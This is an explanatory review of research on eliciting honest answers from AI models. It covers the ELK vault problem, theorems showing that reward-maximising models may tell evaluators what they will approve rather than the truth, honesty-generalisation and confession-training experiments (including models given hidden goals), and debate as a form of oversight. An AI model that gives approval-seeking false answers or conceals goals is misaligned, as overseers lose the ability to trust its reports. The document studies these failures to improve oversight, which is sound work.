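Friedl and colleagues first consider an evaluator whose mistakes the model can learn to predict. In an example with invented figures, the engineer nearly always overlooks a certain kind of timing fault, and the model has learned this. The model is 95% sure that a new program is faulty, but 90% sure that the engineer will label it correct. Answering "correct" earns the reward 90% of the time and answering "faulty" only 10%, so a model that maximises its reward will give the answer it believes is false. The theorem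 shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that performs optimally in training is dishonest.

Random labelling errors don't have this effect. If the engineer had no blind spot but mislabelled a random tenth of all programs, "faulty" would earn the reward 86% of the time, and honest answers would still earn the most reward. Real models don't reach the optimum the theorem describes, and in experiments they copy some of their supervisors' mistakes and avoid others.

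The other theorem covers the case where people label only what they are sure about. Here the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. While the evaluator is always right, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer are the same behaviour, so a model that seeks the evaluator's approval everywhere is also optimal for giving true answers in training. If training could produce any optimal model, it could produce that one. Outside training, when the engineer misjudges a program, the model would give the engineer's wrong answer.

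This theorem generalizes Christiano and colleagues' argument about the vault, and its conclusion is just as limited. An optimal model *must* be dishonest if the evaluator has learnable blind spots in training, and it *may* be dishonest even if the evaluator is perfect in training. The theorem doesn't give a probability for the second case. It is consistent with a training method that produces an honest model 999 times in 1,000, and with one that never does.

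### How much the assumptions matter

The result about perfect evaluators also requires the training method to be *indifferent* between models that perform equally well in training. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, as far as developers can tell, the method might produce either model. The paper's abstract omits this condition and says that no method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce honesty, which is a stronger claim than the proof establishes. A method that uses only such feedback can still tend to find one policy before the other because of the model's design or the way training adjusts it. If developers knew of a tendency strong enough to rule out the dishonest policy, the theorem would no longer apply.

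The theorem's conclusion depends largely on the indifference assumption. Once we assume that training might produce either model, it isn't surprising that it might produce the wrong one. The theorem is still useful because it shows that an optimist needs some reason beyond good labels to think that training favours the honest policy.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that, for a particular design, training will favour models that use the facts to explain what people write over models that merely imitate it. In this design, the training data records that a certain source made a claim, rather than presenting the claim as fact. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable, which the model can use to explain why the source made it. Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to this general kind of system, a predictor with no goals of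 its own. The two claims can't both be true of the same system unless the tendency towards factual explanations is too weak to rule out imitation.

Developers could also look beyond behaviour to a model's internal workings. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed using the predictor's internal workings to find out why it normally expects the diamond to appear on camera. Ordinarily, the reason is that light bounces off a diamond that hasn't moved. If the predictor expected the diamond to appear for some other reason, the system would raise an alarm, and nobody would have to trust the reporter. The idea has proved hard to make precise. According to Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is "mostly on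 the back burner".

Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the model share the same set of variables, so that a question about the diamond refers to something the model represents. A very alien model might have no such variable, which would make it unclear what an honest answer was. Dropping this assumption would probably make the problem harder. The theorems also cover only questions about a variable's value, such as whether a program works, and not questions about what causes what.

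### Which policy does training favour?

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks fit simple patterns earlier in training than complicated ones. If this tendency determines whether a model learns to translate what it knows or to simulate a person, the outcome depends on which is simpler.

Christiano and colleagues saw reasons to think that either a direct translator or a human simulator could be the simpler policy. The translator may be simpler because it needs only to locate a few concepts in knowledge the predictor already has, whereas the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But translation may get harder as predictors grow, while people's picture of the world stays the same size. Counting the people in a room is easy for a reporter whose predictor represents solid bodies, harder if the predictor represents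 molecules, and harder again if it represents atoms or physical fields. At some point, simulating a person could become simpler than translating.

If this is right, whether correct feedback produces honesty depends on the task, and success on an easy task could be falsely reassuring. The centre suggested toy versions of the vault, including a grid in which a robot pushes coloured rocks around and a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. It expected ordinary training on labelled examples to work there, because it saw little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than honest answering. Success on the grid would therefore be weak evidence that the same training would work on a model whose knowledge is much further from human concepts.

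Harris and colleagues tried to push training towards the better policy by telling the model how good its evaluator was. In one experiment, a small language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The researchers deliberately used a faulty reward that gave the model credit for agreeing with wrong answers, and a label in the prompt described how easily the evaluator would accept them. After training, they gave the model a label it had never seen, which described the evaluator as impossible to sway. The model's average accuracy was then 74%, compared with 52% for a model trained without labels and 48% for one trained with randomly shuffled labels.

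The averages combine two different outcomes. The researchers trained the model nine times, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. In six runs the model learned to adjust to the label, and in the other three it went on agreeing with users much as the original model had. The experiment was also easier than the vault problem. Wherever the label described a fairly strict evaluator, the training reward was already higher for rejecting a wrong answer than for accepting it, so the final test required the model to continue a pattern it had seen.

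A second experiment had no such examples. The researchers trained a model only on politically slanted writing, labelled by its slant, and then asked it for unbiased writing. An AI grader judged 65% of the results even-handed. The figure was 82% for the original model and 50% when the training text was unlabelled, so the labels prevented less than half of the decline.

A similar idea from the contest was to train a model on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model might instead learn to simulate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the training data, and that this evaluator could still miss some kinds of tampering. Testing the model on one-digit sums, where people know what a perfect evaluator would say, cannot rule this out.

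Theory doesn't settle whether correct feedback will produce honesty, and developers can't reliably control the outcome. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that developers have "only very crude tools to control how models generalize". They can, however, use questions to which someone knows the answer to check which policy a model has learned.

The code example would make a suitable experiment. Researchers could pick a kind of fault that the engineer can't detect but that shows up when the program is run on the right inputs. They would leave programs with that fault out of training, so that all the engineer's training labels were correct, and then ask the model about those programs. A model that predicts correctness would call them faulty, and one that predicts the engineer's labels would call them correct. The researchers would first need evidence that the model can detect the fault.

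## Does truthfulness carry over from checkable to uncheckable questions?

Christiano designed an experiment of this kind earlier in 2021, before he and his colleagues published the vault problem. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* asks whether a model trained to answer honestly where people can check its answers will still do so where they can't. The test case is a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations between them. People who speak only English want to ask it about French sentences.

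### The French experiment

Some of the English speakers' questions are about grammar, such as why *tu vas* would have been a mistake in a certain sentence. Others are about definitions, such as what *défendre* means there, or about tone, such as whether the speaker is angry or sad. The English speakers can look up grammar and definitions, so they train the model on those, but they can't check its answers about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, though, because angry and sad sentences tend to continue differently and it predicts those continuations well.

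Christiano set this out as a grid:

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to make predictions | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

A tick marks behaviour that the developers have trained for. The question mark shows what the experiment tests, which is whether a model that has learned everything else in the grid also gives accurate answers about tone. Bilingual speakers, who helped only with grammar and definitions during training, now judge those answers.

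A wrong answer about tone could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it has the knowledge but doesn't report it, which is the failure Christiano wanted to find. We can't tell which from a low score on tone alone, since tone may simply be harder than grammar. He therefore suggested comparing two models on the same category, only one of which had been trained on correct answers in that category. That model's score serves as the ceiling.

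Christiano wanted between three and five categories because he thought the real problem would have no more, even though machine learning usually generalises better from a thousand varied examples of a task. People can answer some questions quickly, others with careful thought, and others only through an analysis thorough enough to catch careful people's mistakes. The remaining questions are ones people never get right. A model therefore has to make a few large jumps between categories, and nobody can supply correct answers for the last one. He still thought variety within a category might help. Researchers could test, for example, whether a wider range of questions about eighth-grade French texts improves answers about college-level ones.

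The grid has a middle row because Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would not work. Asked about tone, the model might reply that *en colère* means "angry", which is a correct definition but doesn't answer the question. An English speaker can see that, and can also recognise the right sort of answer, such as that the word *fin* suggests sadness more than anger, without knowing whether it is true. Supervisors can therefore reward answers about tone for being plausible, and answers about grammar and definitions for being accurate. They can also compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning of the sentence, or ask about the same phrase in several contexts and check that the answers agree. A model that does well on all of these tests is either truthful about tone or very good at producing convincing false answers. Since it has to be truthful about grammar and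 definitions, being truthful about everything may be the easiest policy to learn.

Even so, Christiano's gut feeling was that the chance of a strong positive result was only about 50%. He did not expect a model like GPT-3 to become a human simulator, but he thought generalisation could fail for many more ordinary reasons. He used the estimate mainly to defend starting with French, despite his worry that pretraining had made the subject too familiar. If the experiment was as likely to fail as to succeed, researchers could wait to address that worry until they had a positive result to explain.

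### Would plausible answers hide the failure?

One commenter on the post put the chance of a negative result above 80% and was especially wary of rewarding plausibility, which produces plausible answers that need not be correct. If honesty about grammar doesn't carry over to tone on its own, the extra reward would hide the problem by making the answers about tone much more convincing but only somewhat more accurate.

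Christiano replied that there are many bad ways to answer a question, and each stricter check eliminates more of them. Eventually only policies that could pass any number of checks would remain, and truth-telling might be the easiest of those to learn. The commenter doubted that the checks would narrow things down so far. Completely honest answers would pass, but so would coherent answers that were often wrong, and answers at every level of accuracy in between. Christiano thought this underestimated how hard it is to be coherent, because a model can't keep its answers consistent without understanding what people mean by the words. He added that nobody had really tried checking for consistency, for instance by asking several questions about one text and seeing whether the answers agreed, and the commenter accepted this.

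Whether truthfulness carries over probably depends largely on whether the checks can catch mistakes that the supervisors would make themselves. The French phrase *C'est du propre!* literally describes something as clean, but French speakers say it in disgust. An English speaker translating it word by word would take it for praise, so a check that compares the claimed tone with the literal meaning would penalise the true answer and reward the false one. Adding more checks of this sort would push the model further towards false answers. Where the tone does follow from the words, the checks are harmless and may help. A model can have a good sense of tone without knowing what an English question about tone is asking for, and Christiano hoped that rewarding sensible answers would teach it what the question means.

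Another commenter warned that the result could be hard to interpret. Suppose a model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and a model trained only on plausibility does so 17% of the time. The correct answers may have taught the first model something new about tone, so the seven-point difference could arise because the second model lacks that knowledge or because it has the knowledge but doesn't report it. Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result. He was more interested in individual sentences on which the original model is incoherent, the plausibility-trained model is coherent but wrong, and the model trained on correct answers is right.

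### Easy questions and hard ones

Nobody appears to have published the French experiment as Christiano described it, with tone held out, plausibility rewarded and bilingual judges at the end. Evans also recommended training the held-out answers to be plausible, but the closest experiments since then have not done so, and the argument about plausibility is still unsettled. Researchers have instead tested whether correct answers to some questions improve a model's answers to others.

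In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) divided four sets of questions into easy and hard, using human measures such as school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. They gave Llama-2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, correct answers to either easy or hard questions and tested it on other hard ones. In the simplest version, the model saw eight or ten examples in its prompt. In another, the researchers fine-tuned it on 160 examples.

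Their measure, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), resembles PGR but starts from the model's own score without any examples:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{score with easy examples} - \text{score with none}}{\text{score with hard examples} - \text{score with none}}$$

All three scores are for hard questions. With examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every human measure of difficulty. Fine-tuning gave similar results on three of the four question sets and worse results on mathematical word problems. For college science and mathematics questions, high-school examples in the prompt worked as well as college ones. Easier examples worked less well. Eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

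Llama-2 is long out of date, so these figures are only of historical interest, but the design is still useful because it can detect both failures. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 hard questions right with no examples, 58 with easy examples and 60 with hard ones. Its SGR is (58 − 50) / (60 − 50), or 80%. The model was able to answer at least two questions that it got wrong with easy examples. It probably lacks the knowledge for most of the 40 that it gets wrong even with hard examples. A model can therefore have a high SGR and still get many questions wrong. Like PGR, SGR can't show whether the model's supervisors would have believed its mistakes.

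Ten school-level examples can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples drew out knowledge from pretraining. To check whether the model had only picked up the format of the questions, they tried trivially simple examples in the same format, and the scores still depended on how hard the examples were. They could not rule out that Llama-2 had seen some of the test questions before.

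Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argued that such results had been too optimistic. They defined a hard question as one that models tend to get wrong. For each of six datasets they collected the answers of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, then fitted a formula that testing organisations use for school exams:

$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

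Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Models usually improved most on the groups closest in difficulty to the one they trained on. On one set of exam questions, models trained on the easiest group got noticeably worse from about the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. Some scores fell below those of the same model without fine-tuning.

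The two papers disagree partly because they mean different things by "hard". Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between most human measures of difficulty and difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. They therefore distrust the human measures, because a "hard" set chosen by people may be full of questions that are easy for models. They are right if the aim is to measure the limits of a model's abilities. But a model can know more than its supervisors only on questions that are harder for people than for the model, and sorting questions by model difficulty tends to keep those out of the hardest groups.

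Their experiment is also less able to tell the two failures apart. It compares each model with the same model before fine-tuning, not with a copy trained on questions of the same difficulty, so a lack of improvement on the hardest group may only mean that the model doesn't know the answers. Scores that fell below the starting point are more informative, because the model had been answering those questions correctly and so must have had the knowledge, although fine-tuning may have damaged it. Canavan and colleagues found that probes trained on easy questions were unreliable too.

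### Correct labels and the wrong lesson

Uncheckable questions may differ from checkable ones in ways other than difficulty. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tried 69 combinations of training and test material. They worked with reward models, which pick the better of two responses to an instruction, and mostly used one built from LLaMA-30B, which is now outdated.

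They estimated the model's ceiling by training a copy on up to 650 examples of the test material, and defined a measure called elicitation:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on other material}}{\text{accuracy after training on the test material}}$$

Suppose a model is trained on English instructions and then judges responses to Spanish ones. If it doesn't know Spanish, its accuracy and its ceiling are both low, so the ratio between them stays high. If it knows Spanish but training on English doesn't lead it to use that knowledge, the ratio falls. The ratio makes results look better than they are, because random guessing picks the better of two responses half the time. With a ceiling of 96%, guessing gives an elicitation of 52%.

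A model trained only on Python programming tasks still reached 87% elicitation on questions about American history. Clymer and colleagues then built tests to find out what it had learned. In one, the instruction mentioned that the responder would get $100 for disobeying it, and the reward model preferred the disobedient response. In others, it favoured responses that repeated human misconceptions or reasoning errors. Copies trained on the test material usually scored close to 100%, so the model could tell which response was right but had not used that knowledge.

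The model may instead have learned to favour responses that look like ordinary internet text. Over all the tests, it was right 66% of the time, but it agreed 70% of the time with a rule that picked the more predictable response. This is a real case of the problem in the vault example, since training found the wrong policy even though the labels were correct. Here, though, the wrong policy was favouring typical text rather than trying to work out what a supervisor believed.

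Other training methods helped only a little. The researchers tried seven methods on 15 combinations where ordinary fine-tuning had done badly. Even the best method scored near or below chance on six of them. Larger models did better on ordinary changes of subject but, on average, no better on tests designed to expose models that had learned the wrong lesson. The models ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about today's models. But it fits Christiano's doubt that, if this kind of generalisation fails now, it will appear later just because models are smarter.

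*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) reports more encouraging results on misconceptions. Models fine-tuned to answer some categories of TruthfulQA truthfully also became more truthful on the other categories. Learning the truth about one topic doesn't teach a model facts about another, so the training must have changed which of its existing answers the model gave. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and a model could do well on them by learning to say "no", so the researchers also tested the models on a separate set of misconceptions and found improvement there too. The experiment can therefore detect knowledge that a model had not been reporting, but it can't show whether the remaining mistakes come from missing knowledge or from knowledge the model still isn't reporting.

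The training examples probably account for much of the difference. In TruthfulQA, the popular answer and the true one conflict, so a model that repeats what people usually write gets the training questions wrong. In most ordinary exam questions and instructions, the two agree, so training on them doesn't teach a model to choose the true answer over the popular one. Supervisors who want truthfulness to carry over should therefore look for checkable questions that most people get wrong. But they can find these only where someone knows the true answer, so a model may still learn to trust experts rather than report what it has worked out for itself.

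### Asking models about themselves

A model's own inner workings are a useful subject for these experiments because no textbook describes them for a particular model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) was an early attempt, in which researchers trained models to predict which questions they could answer. The researchers wanted to know how honesty generalises from easy to hard questions and from one field to another. The skill partly carried over to new fields, but the models' confidence became a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

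Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closest to the structure of Christiano's grid. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, is always choosing between two condos. The options differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each character a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character picks the option with the higher total

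$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character without ever showing them the weights.

The models' new choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. This puts them in the top row of the grid, since they had the knowledge and used it. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the fine-tuning, the models' guesses had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result.

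To test whether accurate reporting carries over, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and questioned them about the other half. The correlations between reported and real weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. GPT-4o's reports now accounted for about 55% of the variation in the real weights, up from about 29%. The models also got better at reporting preferences that the researchers had never trained into them. For GPT-4o, that correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

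The models' own choices provide the evidence of what they know, so this experiment is unusually good at detecting knowledge that a model uses but doesn't report. The models had a good deal of such knowledge, and training on checkable cases led them to report some of it. The test is still much easier than Christiano's. The model learned from 50 characters and was tested on 50 more of the same kind, whereas Christiano's test moves from grammar to tone, which is a different kind of question. The model also had no supervisor whose mistaken beliefs it could copy.

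*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests, as Plunkett and colleagues had acknowledged, that fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact about Macbeth, such as that he likes low ceilings. The model may look up that fact without observing how it decides. This makes no difference to whether the model is truthful about Macbeth, but it matters if the goal is for models to report knowledge that they use and have never stored in a form they can put into words.

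Li, Phuong and Tan fine-tuned models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They found that the models then became more willing to admit to hidden goals in quite different tasks. Trainers can check factual mistakes, but in real use they may have no way to check whether a model is hiding a goal. In the experiment, the researchers knew the goal because they had put it in the model's instructions, so the model could hardly have denied it out of ignorance.

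In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li repeated this with GPT-4.1 and varied only the source of the mistakes. They trained one version of the model to confess to wrong answers that it would never have given on its own, and another to confess to its own errors. They then told each version to defend an answer and conceal any mistake in it, and asked whether the answer was true. The first version confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the second, the difference was 5 points, the same as without this training. The first version was also far more forthcoming about a hidden goal, such as getting a user's email address while acting as a tutor.

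The more honest version was much less truthful. It gave wrong answers to 48% of the factual questions that the original GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, compared with 11% for the version that confessed to its own errors and 9% for the original on a second attempt. Its training examples showed it making a mistake and then confessing, and it learned to do both. Chaurasia and colleagues concluded that the method is suitable only for auditing models, not for producing ones for people to use. They tested one model, mostly with a single random seed, and could not establish why the source of the mistakes mattered so much.

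Researchers at Anthropic also found that training models to admit their own lies carried over poorly to new types of lie. They got open-weight models to lie in 12 different settings, then fine-tuned the same models to say whether they had lied, holding out half the types of lie for testing. The score is the chance that a model rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie it included, but the score on the other types was only about 0.70 to 0.75, and larger models with no such training often did better. It is unclear whether the poor scores mean that honesty failed to carry over or that the models had no usable record of having lied.

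Some of the apparent benefit of honesty training may come from fine-tuning of any kind. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes experiments on models that have learned the answers to certain questions but have also learned to withhold them, so a false answer suggests that the model is withholding information. The researchers fine-tuned these models on several datasets designed to encourage honesty. Fine-tuning on a control dataset, Alpaca, which contains ordinary requests and replies not focused on honesty, also produced high honesty scores.

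## Can people without the knowledge get true answers with AI help?

Besides training a model to be truthful, people might get true answers by questioning a model they don't fully trust. Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022 with ten people from a data-labelling company. Five answered MMLU exam questions, and five answered questions about QuALITY stories under the five-minute limit. Each person first answered 100 questions with an AI assistant, then a different 100 alone.

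The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters. Participants could type anything into a chat window, and they could clear the conversation to check whether the model would repeat its answer. The researchers put the full text of each story into the model's prompt. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible if nobody knew the answers. This probably made little difference, since accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

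| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the model beat both people alone and the model alone, and they closed more than half of the difference in scores between unaided people and experts. The researchers excluded from these figures one participant in each group who scored far higher than the rest without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). They thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Excluding them preserves the knowledge gap the design needs, but it also removes the two people the model was least likely to help.

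Participants learned to trust the assistant on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the chat in between, and looked for contradictions. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. They also found that the assistant agreed with them too readily. It corrected itself when they pointed out a real mistake, but it also went along with their misunderstandings.

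The assistant made people more confident as well as more accurate. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time, so a supervisor who accepted those answers without further checking would have been wrong nearly one time in five.

### Whose knowledge was it?

*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants did worse on the exam questions when their conversations were longer. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. The researchers suggest that people may often have answered by themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This evidence is weak because people probably also talk for longer when a question is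 hard.

A rough calculation shows that the strategy could have been enough, though. Suppose people know the answers to 43 out of 100 questions with four options each, and guess the other 57. They get about 14 of the guesses right and score 57, as the participants did. If they instead ask the model about those 57 questions and accept all its answers, and it is right 57% of the time, they get about 32 of them right and score 75. The participants got the same score with the model's help, but people in this example reach it without catching any of the model's mistakes. The calculation assumes that people know exactly which questions they can answer, and that the model does no worse on questions that people find hard.

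This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same people would raise its score only to about 97%, and they would accept every mistake it made outside their own knowledge.

The strategy can't explain the results on the stories, since the participants had no prior knowledge of them. The length of the conversation made no significant difference there either. These results are therefore better evidence that people can get true answers from an unreliable model by checking its claims, at least when they can look up its quotations.

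The same researchers then ran two experiments on subjects few people know anything about: contract law, evidence law, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model got three of the four right when asked directly. According to *Confirmation bias*, participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

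Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation began. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most to a supervisor, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

In 72 cases, a participant gave the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants noticed the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model that was wrong but consistent would be much harder to catch this way.

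In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the lists scored 73% and those without them 74%, while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Poor suggestions may be part of the reason the lists didn't help. Experts who looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to help.

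Doing their own research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. One wrote that they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But some increase in confidence is reasonable. If a model is usually right and a search turns up nothing against its answer, that answer is somewhat more likely to be true, and participants did move less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones. However, a layperson's search may turn up nothing either way, and that should hardly count as evidence.

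Ten other people did the research without AI help, and they also averaged 73%. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Twenty minutes of searching was therefore enough for some people to do much better than the model, though the group is too small to show that the model's answers held good researchers back.

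### Making two models argue

When a model is right 75% of the time, people can score 75% by accepting every answer without checking it. Researchers can rule this out with *consultancy*, in which they assign an answer to a model, the consultant, and have it argue for that answer. A judge questions the consultant and then decides which answer is right. The assigned answer is wrong in half of the sessions, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will score 50%.

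In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way to train models. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims, including ones the judge would have missed. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, telling the truth is the best way to win, and training models to win will make them truthful. Consultancy serves as the comparison because it has no opponent. It is meant as a worst case of training on human ratings, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half of the time, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't set out to do.

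The first experiments found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, with supporting quotations. They then gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the story on screen. The workers did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and worst with only the story.

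The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the researchers added rebuttals and gave a smaller group of judges up to five minutes for each decision. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, reports that judges were right 75% of the time when they saw only quotations and 72% when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was not statistically significant.

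Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a different design. Their judges couldn't open the story at all. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters were people standing in for more capable AI, and many of them belonged to New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge could ask questions and decide whether to continue. The researchers scored each judge with the formula

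$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once and gives each answer 50% scores −1. One who continues twice and ends up 90% sure of the right answer scores about −0.25, but one who ends up 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4. This makes it worthwhile for judges to report how sure they really are, and to stop when another round is unlikely to help.

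Judges were right 84% of the time in debates and 74% in consultancies. Their average score under the formula was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. Judges in consultancies would have scored better by stopping immediately and giving each answer 50%. Some of their mistakes were very confident, which pulled their average down. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions.

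Most of the mistakes had identifiable causes. In 52% of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the wrongly judged debates, the debater with the right answer had failed to use important evidence from the story that a better debater might have used. Judges also contributed by ending a quarter of the wrongly judged debates after one round, before either side could respond to the other.

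Debate showed no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time in its debates and 80% in its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it argued badly for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its poor arguments for wrong answers made judges suspicious.

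AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges who had trained for the task were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

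| | Who argued | Could the judge open the story? | Without arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | Yes, for a limited time | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | No | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No | 60% | 78% | 88% |

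All of these experiments used QuALITY stories, but much of their disagreement comes from what they gave judges when there was no debate. Parrish and colleagues gave judges the story and the quotations with or without a debate, so their experiments measured what arguments add to evidence, and they found no benefit. Khan and colleagues' judges scored 60% without a debate, but they had no evidence, so the rise to 88% with a debate includes the value of the quotations.

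Consultancy is a fairer comparison, because consultants can quote the story too. But a consultant defending a wrong answer won't quote the passage that refutes it, while an opponent in a debate will. Debate may therefore work more by giving someone a reason to find that passage than by helping judges weigh arguments.

The debaters' skill probably explains most of the difference between the two experiments with AI debaters. Consultancy scores were almost the same in both, but debate scores were ten points higher in the experiment that used a newer model and selected its arguments. Even in that experiment, when judges chose the wrong answer, the most common reason was a weak argument from the debater defending the right answer.

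Khan and colleagues point out that their results depend on verified quotations. Without such quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was correct, and the judge couldn't tell. Much expert knowledge can't be quoted from a document that both sides accept.

### Judges with opinions and biases

The judges of these stories began with no opinion about the answer, which is unusual outside an experiment. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims people already disagree about. Human judges were right 70% of the time after a debate, and debate again did better than consultancy.

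Carro and colleagues made the task harder by choosing unfamiliar scientific and technological topics and providing no shared document. For example, a judge might start out believing that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, then read two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debating American policy towards them in the 1970s. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. In a separate group, accuracy barely changed with consultancy, going from 51% to 49%.

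This improvement is real but modest. The judges in the debate group had started below 50%, so their score would have risen by about nine of the 16 points if the debate had only confused them into guessing at random. A score of 58% is also poor when there are only two options. The result suggests that debate is much less effective when judges have nothing to check the debaters' claims against.

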